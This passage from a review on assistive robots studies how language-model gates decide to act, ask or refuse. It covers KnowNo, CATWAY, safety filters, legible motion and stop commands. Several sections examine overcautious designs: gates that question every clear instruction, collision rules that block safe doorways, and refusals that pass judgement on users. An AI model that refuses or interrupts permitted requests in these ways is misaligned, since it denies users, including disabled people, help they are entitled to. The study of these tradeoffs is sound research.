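People also seem to act on a guess when mistakes are easy to undo. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. About three quarters of the conversations contained a clarification question, but the questions were mostly about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern on the other side. The researchers found only one ambiguous use of a word like "this" or "that" near the subject of a later clarification question. Builders usually acted on a guess and waited for a correction, often after asking "like that?".

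Language models asked more often than human builders about unclear references and less often about the task. When one instruction mentioned "the previous one", the human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work, while a model asked which of two things the phrase meant.

The builders could fix a misplaced Minecraft block in a few seconds, so they had little reason to ask for clarification. A robot that handles hot tea should not copy their habits, because a correction can't undo a spill. For reversible actions, though, acting first and accepting corrections may suit a user who communicates slowly better than asking a series of questions.

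### What a guaranteed success rate leaves out

These calculations all assume accurate probabilities, which language models often don't provide. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method that doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns uncertain scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

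In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model generates four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model to choose the correct option by letter, and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as a confidence score for that option.

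To interpret the model's confidence, the researchers collect a calibration set of scenarios with known correct answers. Suppose there are 400 scenarios and the designer wants the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time. For each scenario, the software calculates a score equal to one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model had little confidence in that option. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 401 × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 361st. If that score is 0.8, the robot will keep every option in which the model has at least 0.2 confidence.

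If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay in the set, and the robot asks the user to choose. If it assigns 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot acts. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

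If new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the prediction set contains the right option at least 90% of the time. This basic guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios, so the rate could be lower with an unlucky calibration set. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter cutoff, chosen so that the rate is at least 90% for 99% of possible calibration sets.

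The guarantee covers the robot's overall success rate, which differs from its success rate when it acts without asking. Suppose the robot asks in half of all scenarios, and the right option is missing from the set in 10% of all scenarios. If all of those failures occur when the set contains only one option, the guarantee still holds even though the robot is wrong in one in five of the actions it takes without asking.

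It also counts all failures equally. A robot could reach 90% while failing every task that involved boiling water, if those tasks made up no more than a tenth of the total and it did the rest correctly. It doesn't automatically apply in a new place, either. A calibration set from a laboratory kitchen doesn't cover a bedroom full of medical equipment, or a user whose speech sounds different from the examples.

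The proof assumes that people answer the robot's questions accurately. If the robot asks in 30% of scenarios and misreads one answer in ten, the guaranteed success rate could drop from 90% to 87%.

Derner's review describes several later attempts to build on KnowNo. Introspective planning, from 2024, improves the confidence scores by having the model retrieve examples of earlier reasoning. Another 2024 method limits how often the robot asks for help, and two from 2026 ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking. These methods mostly choose between acting and asking. A few newer gates can also refuse, including CLARA, SafeGate and the gate from the smart-home benchmark TRUST-NAV. Their designers set the thresholds or rules by hand instead of deriving them from how serious different errors would be.

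### Getting usable probabilities from a language model

A rule that weighs the consequences of acting, asking or refusing needs accurate probabilities, and a model that misses an ambiguity will classify the instruction as clear. In *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) gave three small language models ambiguous instructions about coloured blocks and bowls, such as a request to move "a few" blocks. Gemma2-9B recognised 80% of the ambiguities, Mistral-7B 28% and Llama3-8B 13%.

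The researchers then had the models debate, with one proposing a question and the other two agreeing or objecting. Debate raised the success rate to 77% when Mistral led and 40% when Llama led, but lowered it to 48% when Gemma led, well below Gemma's result alone. The debates took 22 to 28 seconds on average, which may be longer than asking the user would take. The scores also cover only ambiguous instructions, so a model that questioned every instruction would score 100%. All three models are now old, but the study still shows that debating with other models can make a good model perform worse.

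KnowNo relies on the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, but many current commercial models don't provide them. Designers can instead have the model state a probability, or give it the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. Neither method is reliable by itself, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Derner tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, which are among the smaller, cheaper models in their families. He ran each with and without a short reasoning step, for six configurations in all. CATWAY has the model classify an instruction ten times, then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the ten votes and three ratings to estimate the four probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and didn't change it afterwards.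 In cross-validation on those instructions, the combined estimate had an average log-loss (lower is better) of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the votes alone and 0.39 for the model's stated probabilities.

The ratings matter because the votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. To see the difficulty, consider a gate that uses only the votes. It can't treat ten out of ten as certainty, so it adds a small number ν to the count for each of the four conditions. If all ten votes are for "clear", the probabilities become

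p(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and ν / (10 + 4ν) for each of the others.

Substituting these into the rule for executing gives 10 + ν > 25ν, so the gate acts only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. On the calibration data, ν was 0.447 for Gemma and 0.562 for Haiku, both without reasoning. Both gates therefore asked about every instruction that the model had unanimously called clear, and neither executed any clear instructions on any test set.

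Asking the user even after a unanimous "clear" vote was defensible in the household test, where 38 of Gemma's 199 such votes were wrong. In two new settings, all 42 were right, so the questions wasted the user's time. GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, with a ν of 0.398, narrowly avoided the same problem. CATWAY avoids it because unanimous votes can produce different probabilities, so it can act when the ratings for ambiguity and risk are low.

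### How well CATWAY worked

Derner compared CATWAY with three simpler approaches. One prompted the model to choose between executing, asking and refusing. Another also gave it the loss matrix. The third had the model write a plan for the robot and counted the first step as its decision. The tests used 441 household instructions, 181 instructions for an assembly robot and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, which other researchers wrote. The figures are average losses per instruction across the six configurations:

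| | Household | Two new settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with the loss matrix | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Robot plan | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Conformal rule | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

An average loss of 0.28 is equivalent to about one unnecessary question for every three or four instructions. CATWAY did significantly better than the three simpler approaches in all 18 household comparisons (three approaches in six configurations), 9 of the 18 in the new settings and 10 of the 18 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly worse.

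These comparisons somewhat favour CATWAY, because it learned from 432 labelled examples and the simpler approaches had none. The conformal rule in the last row, adapted from KnowNo's method, used the same examples. CATWAY's average was lower than this rule's in the household test, but the two didn't differ significantly outside it. This suggests that much of the benefit outside the household test came from calibrating on examples, and that CATWAY's particular design added little there. CATWAY also needs eleven model responses per decision, while a prompt needs one. Outside the household test, the prompt with the loss matrix did about as well as CATWAY for four of the six configurations.

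CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any of the six configurations, even after a scripted user confirmed the request. Because each configuration was tested on only 142 instructions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The conformal rule also executed none, and the plain prompt executed only one in 852 decisions, so this result doesn't distinguish CATWAY from either.

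CATWAY's lower average loss came with more interruptions. In the household test, it executed 72% of the clear instructions and questioned or refused the rest, while the plain prompt executed 92%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the losses, which Derner chose as a statement of preference. Operators and disabled users might choose different ones. Because the probabilities don't depend on the loss matrix, a designer could change the losses for each user without refitting the model. Derner also suggests tracking how often people answer a question by confirming the original request unchanged, since a rising share would show that the robot was asking too often. Nobody has yet tested this as a warning sign.

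The experiments used only text, so they did not test robot movement or errors from cameras and microphones. Scripted replies always resolved the ambiguity, whereas a real user's answer may be incomplete or wrong. An AI assistant from the same family as one of the tested models drafted many of the instructions, and one person checked the labels.

Derner also selected CATWAY from 120 variants. He used only calibration data to select it, but he defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, which could have influenced the design. A new test with a fixed gate would be more convincing. The case for deriving decisions from costs doesn't depend on this gate, since the mathematics applies to any source of good probabilities.

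### How people react to refusal

In his matrix, Derner gives refusing a clear instruction a penalty of 4, less than the penalty for executing an ambiguous one. The penalty for refusing may be too low, because a user study he cites, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth, 2026), reports that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

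A designer could respond by raising the losses from refusal. One of Derner's alternative matrices raises the loss from refusing a clear instruction to 8 and an ambiguous one to 5. If the only doubt is safety, the robot then refuses when the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 78% instead of 60%. The threshold for executing stays at a 95% probability that the instruction is clear, because it depends on the losses from executing and asking. The robot therefore asks in some cases where it would have refused, without taking more risks. However, someone who answers slowly may find a question hardly better than a refusal.

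Adding a penalty for correctly refusing an unsafe instruction would be more dangerous. If that penalty reached 2, refusing would never score better than asking on safety grounds, even when the robot was certain that the instruction was unsafe. A preference for robots that try is a good reason to make refusal less frustrating, but it doesn't reduce the danger of an unsafe movement.

People might also accept a partial attempt. If a robot can't reach the top shelf, moving closer and showing the user what is there may be more helpful than refusing. Derner sets a penalty of 3 for executing an infeasible instruction, which seems too high for a harmless attempt like this and too low for a wheelchair that tries to climb a kerb and tips over.

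How a robot refuses can matter too, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) treats it as part of the robot's decision. In one scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, express worry about the danger and refuse, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response on qualities such as safety, trust and who would be to blame if something went wrong. The researchers then use a statistical model of these ratings to decide when and how a simulated robot should refuse. Derner's matrix gives all refusals the same loss, whether or not the robot offers an alternative.

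Zhu and Williams studied requests that both violated a norm and exceeded the robot's abilities. Their results suggest that robots should consistently mention the norm when they reject a command. This also has a practical benefit, because a user who is told only that the robot can't reach a pan of hot oil might move the pan closer.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that the person giving a command should be able to override a machine's objection to it. In one of its examples, a robot refuses a request because the person is an alcoholic, which shows how easily a refusal can become a judgement about how someone should live. This is a particular concern for people who depend on a robot for things that others do without asking permission.

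In CATWAY's tests, by contrast, the right response to an unsafe instruction was to refuse, even when the user insisted. Both positions seem reasonable for different risks. An adult who wants to drink their tea very hot should probably be able to overrule the robot, but they shouldn't be able to make it swing the mug past someone else's face. An override also has to be harder to trigger by accident than an ordinary command, because otherwise the spasm that produced an unsafe request could also confirm it.

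## Safety limits that do not depend on the interpretation

A robot that asks, refuses or accepts an override still relies on an estimate of what the user meant, and some estimates will be wrong. Designers therefore add hard limits, which restrict the device's motion or functions regardless of how the software interprets the input. For example, a powered wheelchair limited to walking pace indoors won't exceed that speed even if the software misreads a command with high confidence.

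A speed cap gives people more time to react and makes a collision less violent. The energy of a moving chair grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts that energy to a ninth. A force cap limits how hard a robot arm can push when it hits something unexpected. A cap of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms, would keep a misdirected arm from pressing hard on someone's chest, but it would also prevent the arm from lifting a full kettle.

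Designers can also limit how long one command lasts. Vanacker and colleagues' wheelchair has a ten-second limit. Cutting it to one second would reduce the distance travelled on one false command from five metres to half a metre, but the user might have to repeat the command ten times as often.

Other limits apply to particular places or functions. Collision avoidance slows or diverts the device when its sensors detect an obstacle. A restricted zone keeps a robotic arm out of a region such as the space around the user's face, though the arm has to be allowed in when the user wants a drink. Some functions respond only to a manual control, as the Lynk & Co's headlights now do while the car is moving. Someone who can't reach a switch might instead use a separate button beside the head that does one thing and needs no interpretation.

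### How far a wheelchair travels before it stops

A wheelchair keeps moving at full speed until the brakes respond, then slows down. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the distances are:

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5 s reaction | Stopping distance, 2 s reaction |
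|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.1 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.9 m | 4.1 m |

At 1.5 m/s with a half-second reaction, the chair covers 0.75 metres before it starts to brake and about 1.13 metres while braking. Going three times as fast makes the stopping distance five times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A half-second delay might be realistic for a sensor connected directly to the brakes. A user who has to notice the danger, puff into a straw and wait for the software to recognise the puff could easily need two seconds. Doubling the deceleration would shorten the 1.9-metre stopping distance to 1.3 metres, but harder braking could throw a person with weak trunk muscles forward.

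A low speed cap makes trips longer. A 30-metre corridor takes 20 seconds at 1.5 m/s and a full minute at 0.5 m/s. Going slowly can also be less safe. Crossing a seven-metre road takes about 5 seconds at 1.5 m/s and 14 seconds at 0.5 m/s, so the user is exposed to traffic for longer. It makes more sense to let the permitted speed depend on how much room the chair has.

### Changing a command as little as possible

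A safety filter is software that sits between the command and the motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones by the smallest amount that makes them safe. In symbols, it chooses

u* = the command u that minimises ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the next state being in S,

where u₀ is the proposed command and S is the set of safe states. A state here includes the chair's speed as well as its position. A chair 30 centimetres from a wall and moving at 1.5 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can now prevent it from doing so. The safe set should therefore contain only states from which the chair can still stop in time.

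Rearranging the stopping formula gives the highest speed at which the chair can approach an obstacle at distance D:

v_max = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t.

With a half-second reaction and the same deceleration, the speed limit is 1.0 m/s at one metre and about 0.17 m/s at ten centimetres. If the user asks for 1.5 m/s with a wall one metre ahead, the filter reduces the command to 1.0 m/s. It doesn't change a command to move at 0.6 m/s or to back away.

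The filter can also change the direction of a movement. Suppose a wall runs alongside the chair, 20 centimetres away, and the user steers towards it at an angle of 30° and a speed of 1.2 m/s. The part of that motion towards the wall is 0.6 m/s and the part along it is 1.04. At this distance the limit towards the wall is about 0.31 m/s, so the filter reduces only that part. The chair keeps nearly all of its forward progress and closes in on the wall more gently. (A real wheelchair can't change direction instantly, so its filter would also have to account for the time it takes to turn.)

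The filter doesn't need to guess the user's destination, so it works just as well when the goal is missing from the software's list. If it runs after the blending step, it can also catch a blended command that would steer the chair straight at a pillar. But the smallest safe change to that command may be to slow down. The chair would then avoid a collision but stop in front of the pillar, without bringing the user any closer to their destination.

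Stopping can be unsafe. A wheelchair that halts on a level crossing puts its user in danger, and a powered knee that locks in the middle of a step could trip the wearer. A robotic arm that stops abruptly while holding a full mug may spill it. Designers have to work out each device's safe state before a filter can keep the device in it.

### The trouble with doorways, tables and beds

Wheelchair users often want to get close to things that a collision-avoidance system treats as obstacles. They need their knees under a table to eat, and the side of the chair against a bed to move across to it.

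A rule that always keeps the chair a fixed distance from obstacles makes this worse. A chair that is 60 centimetres wide and must keep 15 centimetres clear on each side needs a gap of 90 centimetres. It will not enter an 80-centimetre doorway, even though it would fit with 10 centimetres to spare on each side. The same rule would also stop the chair 15 centimetres short of the user's bed.

A limit that depends on speed works much better. Under the formula above, a chair that starts one metre from the table and always moves at the highest permitted speed gets to within five centimetres in about 2.1 seconds. But this limit needs accurate measurements. If the distance reading could be wrong by ten centimetres, the filter has to subtract ten centimetres from every reading, and the chair again stops short. A laser scanner mounted low on the chair may also detect the table's legs but miss its top.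 Better sensors make a device easier to use as well as safer, because they let designers reduce the margins.

In *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021) criticize restrictive safety rules for making shared control less responsive, meaning that the user's commands no longer produce the changes in movement the user wants. They object to systems that ignore the user entirely while the machine carries out a task, sharply reduce the user's share of control near obstacles, or replace any command that breaks a safety rule with one of the machine's own.

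Their alternative combines the user's and the machine's input at an earlier stage. The joystick swings an imaginary goal around the chair at a distance of two metres, instead of directing the motors. If the goal lands on or near an obstacle, the software shifts it towards free space. A motion planner then works out how to drive there without hitting anything. The software repeats the process about 20 times a second, so a new command always moves the goal, even when the planner can't turn the chair immediately.

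Twenty students aged 20 to 35 drove a simulated wheelchair with this system and with one that blends motor commands and gives the user less control when their command looks unsafe. They used a game controller to follow a marked line through a doorway, once with the area clear and once with two people standing near the door. The line was free of collisions throughout, and neither system had information about it. Half of the students started with each system.

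The two systems performed about equally well when the area was clear. When people were near the door, the line turned right just in front of the doorway, and the older system effectively discarded the command to turn because its safety measure rated it unsafe. Almost everyone using the older system failed at the first attempt and had to reverse. Users reversed an average of 2.29 times with the older system and 0.12 times with the new one. The new system also kept significantly closer to the line, took less time and needed less steering, and Jiang and colleagues report that it had no collisions.

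The averages don't fit 20 people making one run each, since two reversals would give 0.10 and three would give 0.15. The figures probably leave out some runs or cover several per person. The difference is still large. The few people who reversed with the new system had all used the older one first and failed at the same doorway. They said they had intervened early to avoid another failure, which suggests that people can learn habits from an overcautious device and keep them after they change to a better one.

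On average, the students agreed that the new system was responsive and would avoid collisions. They disagreed that the older system was responsive and were neutral about whether it would avoid collisions, so blocking more commands evidently didn't make them feel safer.

The experiment shows that a crude safety rule can block a safe manoeuvre and that a better design can permit it. It is weaker evidence about people who want to touch an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues made the push away from obstacles slightly stronger than the pull of the user's recent steering, so that the goal would end up in front of an obstacle. Someone trying to park against a bed would probably still struggle. After the user released the joystick, the chair also kept driving forward until they pulled the joystick back to brake, which would be a poor design for someone whose stop command might go undetected. The system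 still needed frequent steering, which is easier for a healthy student with a game controller than for someone who steers by breath.

### Checking the effect of a command

A limit can restrict what people say to a device or what the device does. The headlight crash shows why the second is safer. Suppose one car refuses any spoken request that mentions headlights, while another refuses any action that would leave the headlights off while it is moving at night:

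| Spoken request | Car that checks the words | Car that checks the effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the headlights" | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Turn off all lights" | Turns the headlights off | Turns off only the cabin lights |
| "Turn on the headlights" | Refuses | Turns them on |

The car that checks words gets two of the three cases wrong. The car that checks the effect would also catch a request for the reading lights that went wrong between the microphone and the switch, because its check comes after all the steps where the error could have occurred.

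The same applies to a robot arm. A rule that blocks requests containing the word "hot" would not block "bring me my tea", but a rule that keeps any full, open cup upright until it is over a table would apply whatever the user called the drink.

To check an effect, the software needs to know the device's state, which its sensors may report wrongly. For example, street lamps might cause a car's light sensor to miss that it is dark. Lynk & Co's rule depends only on whether the car is moving, which is easier to measure. The rule is less precise, since it also stops drivers from using their voice to switch off headlights they left on by day, but that seems a minor inconvenience.

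Whatever a limit checks, it shouldn't block the way back to safety. Suppose a filter requires ten centimetres of clearance and someone pushes a cabinet to within five centimetres of a parked wheelchair. A filter that accepts only commands whose next state is safe would now reject all of them, including reverse, because the first few millimetres of reversing still leave the chair too close. A better rule lets the chair leave the unsafe region gradually. If h is the clearance minus the clearance required, the filter can accept any command for which

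h(next) ≥ h(now) whenever h(now) < 0.

The chair can then stay where it is or move away, but can't move closer. Emergency stops need the same care, because a robotic arm that locks every joint when it detects a collision could hold someone's hand against a table until a helper finds out how to release the hand.

### A language model that cannot move the arm

Designers can also restrict which part of the software can cause movement. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a robot arm that pours drinks and other materials in response to conversational instructions such as "pour the water into the cup on the right". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, interprets the instruction but can't specify positions or paths for the arm.

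If an instruction is ambiguous, the model can look up objects in the scene or ask the user a question, but it cannot call any function that moves the robot. When someone asks for coffee in "the cup" and two cups are in view, the model asks which one. If the answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the task stops. Once the instruction is clear, the model identifies the container to pour from and the one to pour into. The robot then follows a prewritten sequence to pick up the first container, move it, pour, and put it back.

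The software then runs two sets of checks on each action. It first rejects any request that lacks a required field, has a value such as the tilt angle outside its permitted range, or names an object that isn't in the scene. It then plans the arm's movement and tests it against a three-dimensional model of the table, built from a depth camera. If the arm would hit something or couldn't complete the movement, it doesn't move and the planner reports a failure.

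The researchers compared the full system with a fixed script and with the same language model choosing its own order of actions. They ran each of four pouring tasks ten times on a real arm. A trial succeeded if the material reached the right container and the arm put the source container back:

| Task | Full system | Fixed script | Model without set sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
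| Several sources | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Several materials | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cluttered table | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

The full system did best overall, although a simple script was enough for the simplest task. But the table doesn't measure how much harm the checks prevented, because the researchers never tested a robot without them. Even the version without a set sequence kept all the same checks. The success rates also don't show whether a failed trial ended in a harmless refusal or a spill.

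When Hong and colleagues stopped the robot from trying again after a failure, its average success rate fell to 25%. Many first attempts failed because the planner couldn't find a reachable grasp or enough clearance, and a different approach often worked. A robot that refuses every unsafe movement therefore needs a way to look for a safe alternative, or it will refuse most of what people ask. The arm normally returned to a known safe position between the risky stages of a task, such as after grasping and before pouring. Without that step, the average success rate fell to 40%, partly because the arm was more likely to end up in positions from which it couldn't plan its next movement.

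In a further test, the arm successfully put an apple or an orange in a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the remaining trial, its planned path passed the collision check, but the arm hit something as it reached for the fruit. The camera had given the wrong position for an object near the edge of its view, so the check used an inaccurate model of the scene.

The system also checks the path before the arm moves and has no feedback during the movement. If someone then reached across the table, the arm would still follow the approved path. A force cap would be a useful second protection because it limits how hard the arm pushes even when the map is wrong or out of date.

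### A safe movement towards the wrong goal

Hong and colleagues' checks can confirm that a cup is on the table but not that it is the cup the user meant. If the language model picks the wrong cup without asking, the arm can pour the coffee into it at a permitted angle, along a clear path, and pass every check. Similarly, a wheelchair with a perfect safety filter can take someone smoothly to the wrong room.

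Such mistakes are often only a nuisance, though a person who steers by breath may need several minutes to undo one. Some are dangerous even though the movement is gentle. Suppose someone in bed asks a robot arm to clear the cups from the bedside table, and it also moves the call button out of their reach. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and puts the button down carefully. No limit on speed, force or clearance would stop this movement, because it is wrong only in that the user didn't want it.

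## Showing the user the guess and letting them correct it

When a robot arm gently moves the call button out of reach, only the user knows the movement is wrong. To prevent it, they need to know what the arm is about to do and have a way to stop it in time.

With most shared control, users can only infer the software's guess from how the device moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with hiding the guess. If the guess is right, users don't know they could stop steering, so they waste effort by continuing. If it is wrong, they can't see the error until the arm visibly departs from the path they wanted, and by then correcting it takes more input.

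In their simulation, 20 people steered a dot across an 800-pixel workspace towards one of two neighbouring targets. The straight paths to the targets differed by about 2°, so they were about 10 pixels apart at the halfway point. With ordinary assistance, people who stopped there could name the goal the software had inferred in 54% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Movements that give the goal away

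A robot can reveal its goal by taking a path that makes sense for only one object, which roboticists call legible motion. An arm reaching for the left-hand object might swing out to the left first. Liu and colleagues' software chooses the movement m with the highest value of

λ × [ln P(m | inferred goal) − ln P(m | likeliest alternative)] − distance left to the inferred goal.

P(m | goal) is the probability that a person heading for that goal would move that way, and λ sets the weight given to clarity relative to progress.

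Suppose the software guesses that the user wants the cup. Moving the arm straight ahead would leave it 30 centimetres to go, and swinging it left would leave 31. People heading for the cup go straight with probability 0.50, and people heading for the tissues do so with probability 0.45. People heading for the cup swing left with probability 0.40, and people heading for the tissues do so with probability 0.10. With λ = 1, the straight path scores −29.9 and the swing −29.6, so the arm swings left. With λ = 0.5, the arm goes straight.

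In the simulation, people could name the inferred goal in 96% of trials with a moderate setting and 99% with a stronger one, up from 54%. Both settings reduced steering effort and raised people's average rating of how well they collaborated with the robot from about 4 out of 10 to about 7. These ratings were no higher with the stronger setting than with the moderate one, and some people found the stronger setting too assertive.

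Fifteen people then used a game controller to move a real robot arm with six degrees of freedom to one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion cut their average steering input by 27% but made the trials 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). If the researchers averaged input over time, as they did in the simulation, the total effort per trial fell by only about 18%. Most people who tire easily would probably still accept an extra second for that reduction in effort.

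Liu and colleagues didn't test cases where the software was confident in a wrong guess, and they acknowledge that their method could make such guesses harder for users to ignore. The machine's share of control could reach 80%, which was enough to override an equally fast push in the opposite direction. It kept overriding the user until their resistance lowered the software's confidence. If the user let go of the stick, the robot took over completely.

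### On a screen or through headphones

A display can show the guess before the arm moves. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) added four kinds of feedback to VOSA, their camera-based assistance system. A tablet either drew a box around the most likely object or labelled every candidate with a confidence score. A voice in the user's headphones either named the most likely object whenever the guess changed or read out the confidence score of each object that scored above 40%.

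Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling on a cluttered table. They tried each kind of feedback, assistance without feedback, and no assistance. All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the software's guess matched the assigned goal. They also reduced how often the guess changed, and none was significantly better than the others on either measure.

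The inference software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the users. Someone who sees a box around the wrong object can steer in a way that makes it clearer which object they want, which gives the software better evidence.

People differed more in what they liked:

| Preferred interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
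| Voice, likeliest object only | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
| Screen, likeliest object only | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all candidates with scores | 52% | 16% |

Participants liked confidence scores when the scene was simple, but much less when it was cluttered. One found the detailed voice feedback "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Only one form of feedback, the single box in the sorting task, raised trust significantly compared with assistance alone, from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7.

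Belsare and colleagues leave tests with motor-impaired people to future work, and the results could differ. For example, a person who steers by gaze can't check a tablet without changing the signal that controls the arm. Hearing the guess as one spoken word might work better for them.

### Feeling the guess through the arm's response

An arm can also convey the guess by responding more readily in some directions than in others. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, add drag to the arm when the software is unsure of the goal. The amount of drag is proportional to

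d₁ − d₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the user's direction and the robot's. The constant d₁ was 2 in their experiment, and d₂ grows with the software's confidence. When that confidence is half the level that counts as "sure", d₂ is 1. The drag is then 1 towards the inferred goal, 2 sideways and 3 directly away from it, so the arm feels sluggish to a user who disagrees with the guess. Once the software is sure, it replaces the drag with a force that makes the arm follow commands more briskly, especially those towards the inferred goal.

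Twelve people, nine of them with a robotics background, used a joystick and a haptic device (a handheld control that can push back) to have a robot pick up stationery. In some trials they kept to one object, in others they switched to a second, and in the rest they switched and then switched back. Ordinary assistance saved time but didn't significantly reduce the mismatch between the user's direction and the robot's. When people changed their minds twice, it made the mismatch worse than with no assistance. The new method reduced the mismatch and was faster than either ordinary assistance or no assistance, and ten of the twelve participants preferred it.

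Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to better communication, but the added forces also help steer the arm. A fairer test would compare the method with forces of similar strength that carry no information about the goal. As a side effect, the drag slows the arm most when the user is steering directly away from a wrong guess.

### Cancelling, pausing and undoing

A user who spots a wrong guess needs to be able to correct it with few inputs. A cancel command drops the goal, a pause command holds the device still but keeps the goal, and an undo command returns the device to where it was.

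A cancel command is also evidence of what the user wants. After three leftward pulses, the cup had a probability of 0.77 and the tissues 0.23. If the user cancels and the software only stops the arm, without updating these probabilities, the arm may move towards the cup again. If people cancel a movement towards the cup with probability 0.05 when they want it and 0.90 when they want the tissues, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the tissues to 0.84. If spasms trigger the cancel command so often that people who want the cup cancel with probability 0.30, the probability of the tissues rises only to 0.47. The arm should then stay still until it gets more input.

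Undo can restore a device's position, but it can't always reverse the consequences of a movement. A robotic arm that has picked up the wrong cup can put it back, but moving the arm back doesn't reverse a pour or heal an injury from a cut or collision. Undoing a movement can also be dangerous, since a wheelchair that retraces its path may hit someone who has since stepped behind it.

What a stop command must do also depends on the action. An arm that freezes in the middle of a pour keeps pouring, so its stop command has to tilt the cup upright. If tea flows at 30 millilitres a second and the user takes two seconds to react, the arm will already have poured 60 millilitres in the wrong place. A better design would hold the cup level above its target for a few seconds and mark the target on a screen, so that the user can cancel before anything spills.

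### Changing an instruction halfway through

Users may also want to change or add to a request while the robot is working on it. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides what a household robot should do with a new instruction. The robot can interrupt its current job, queue the new one, or ask about missing details. It can also fit the new job into a visit it is already making, for example by switching off a bedside lamp while it tidies the bedroom.

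The designers label each of the robot's skills according to when it can safely break off:

| When it can stop | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Walking to a table | The robot can stop at any time |
| At a safe point | Putting a block in a drawer | It can stop after opening the drawer, placing the block or closing the drawer |
| Only when finished | Putting a ball into a can it is holding | Letting go would drop the ball or the can |

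On 120 written scenarios, CIRRA made the right decision 74% of the time with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. The same model choosing directly among the four options was right 59% of the time, and the best of the methods that rewrite the robot's plan was right 44% of the time. With the larger Qwen3-32B, CIRRA reached 92% and direct choice 88%, so CIRRA's lead over direct choice shrank from 15 percentage points to 4.

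These scores also overstate CIRRA's performance, because the researchers labelled the right answers using the same principles they built into the system. When they supplied a perfect translation of each instruction, CIRRA scored 100%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether users would agree with CIRRA's decisions.

In 125 trials on a humanoid robot, CIRRA made the right decision about 96% of the time and always interrupted the current skill at the right moment. The comparison methods averaged at most 52% for timing, but they did not account for when a skill could be interrupted. The researchers also excluded trials where the robot failed to grasp an object.

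A stop command needs different rules from a new instruction. If the robot is putting the wrong ball into the can and that skill is labelled "only when finished", the user has to wait for it to complete the mistake. The skill has that label because letting go would drop something, but the robot could stop moving and keep its grip. Designers should work out a safe way to stop each skill, even if the robot can't switch to another job from there.

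### When the stop signal uses the same channel

Many people with limited movement have to stop a device with the same straw, switch or electrodes they use to drive it. Conditions that make the device move wrongly can therefore also block the command to stop it.

Suppose a brain-computer interface works badly 5% of the time, perhaps because an electrode has shifted. In good periods it makes a wrong movement in 1% of decisions and detects 90% of stop commands. In bad periods it makes a wrong movement in 20% of decisions and detects only 20% of stop commands. Averaged over time, it detects 86.5% of stop commands. But about half of all wrong movements happen in the bad periods, so the user's first attempt to stop one has only about a 54% chance of working.

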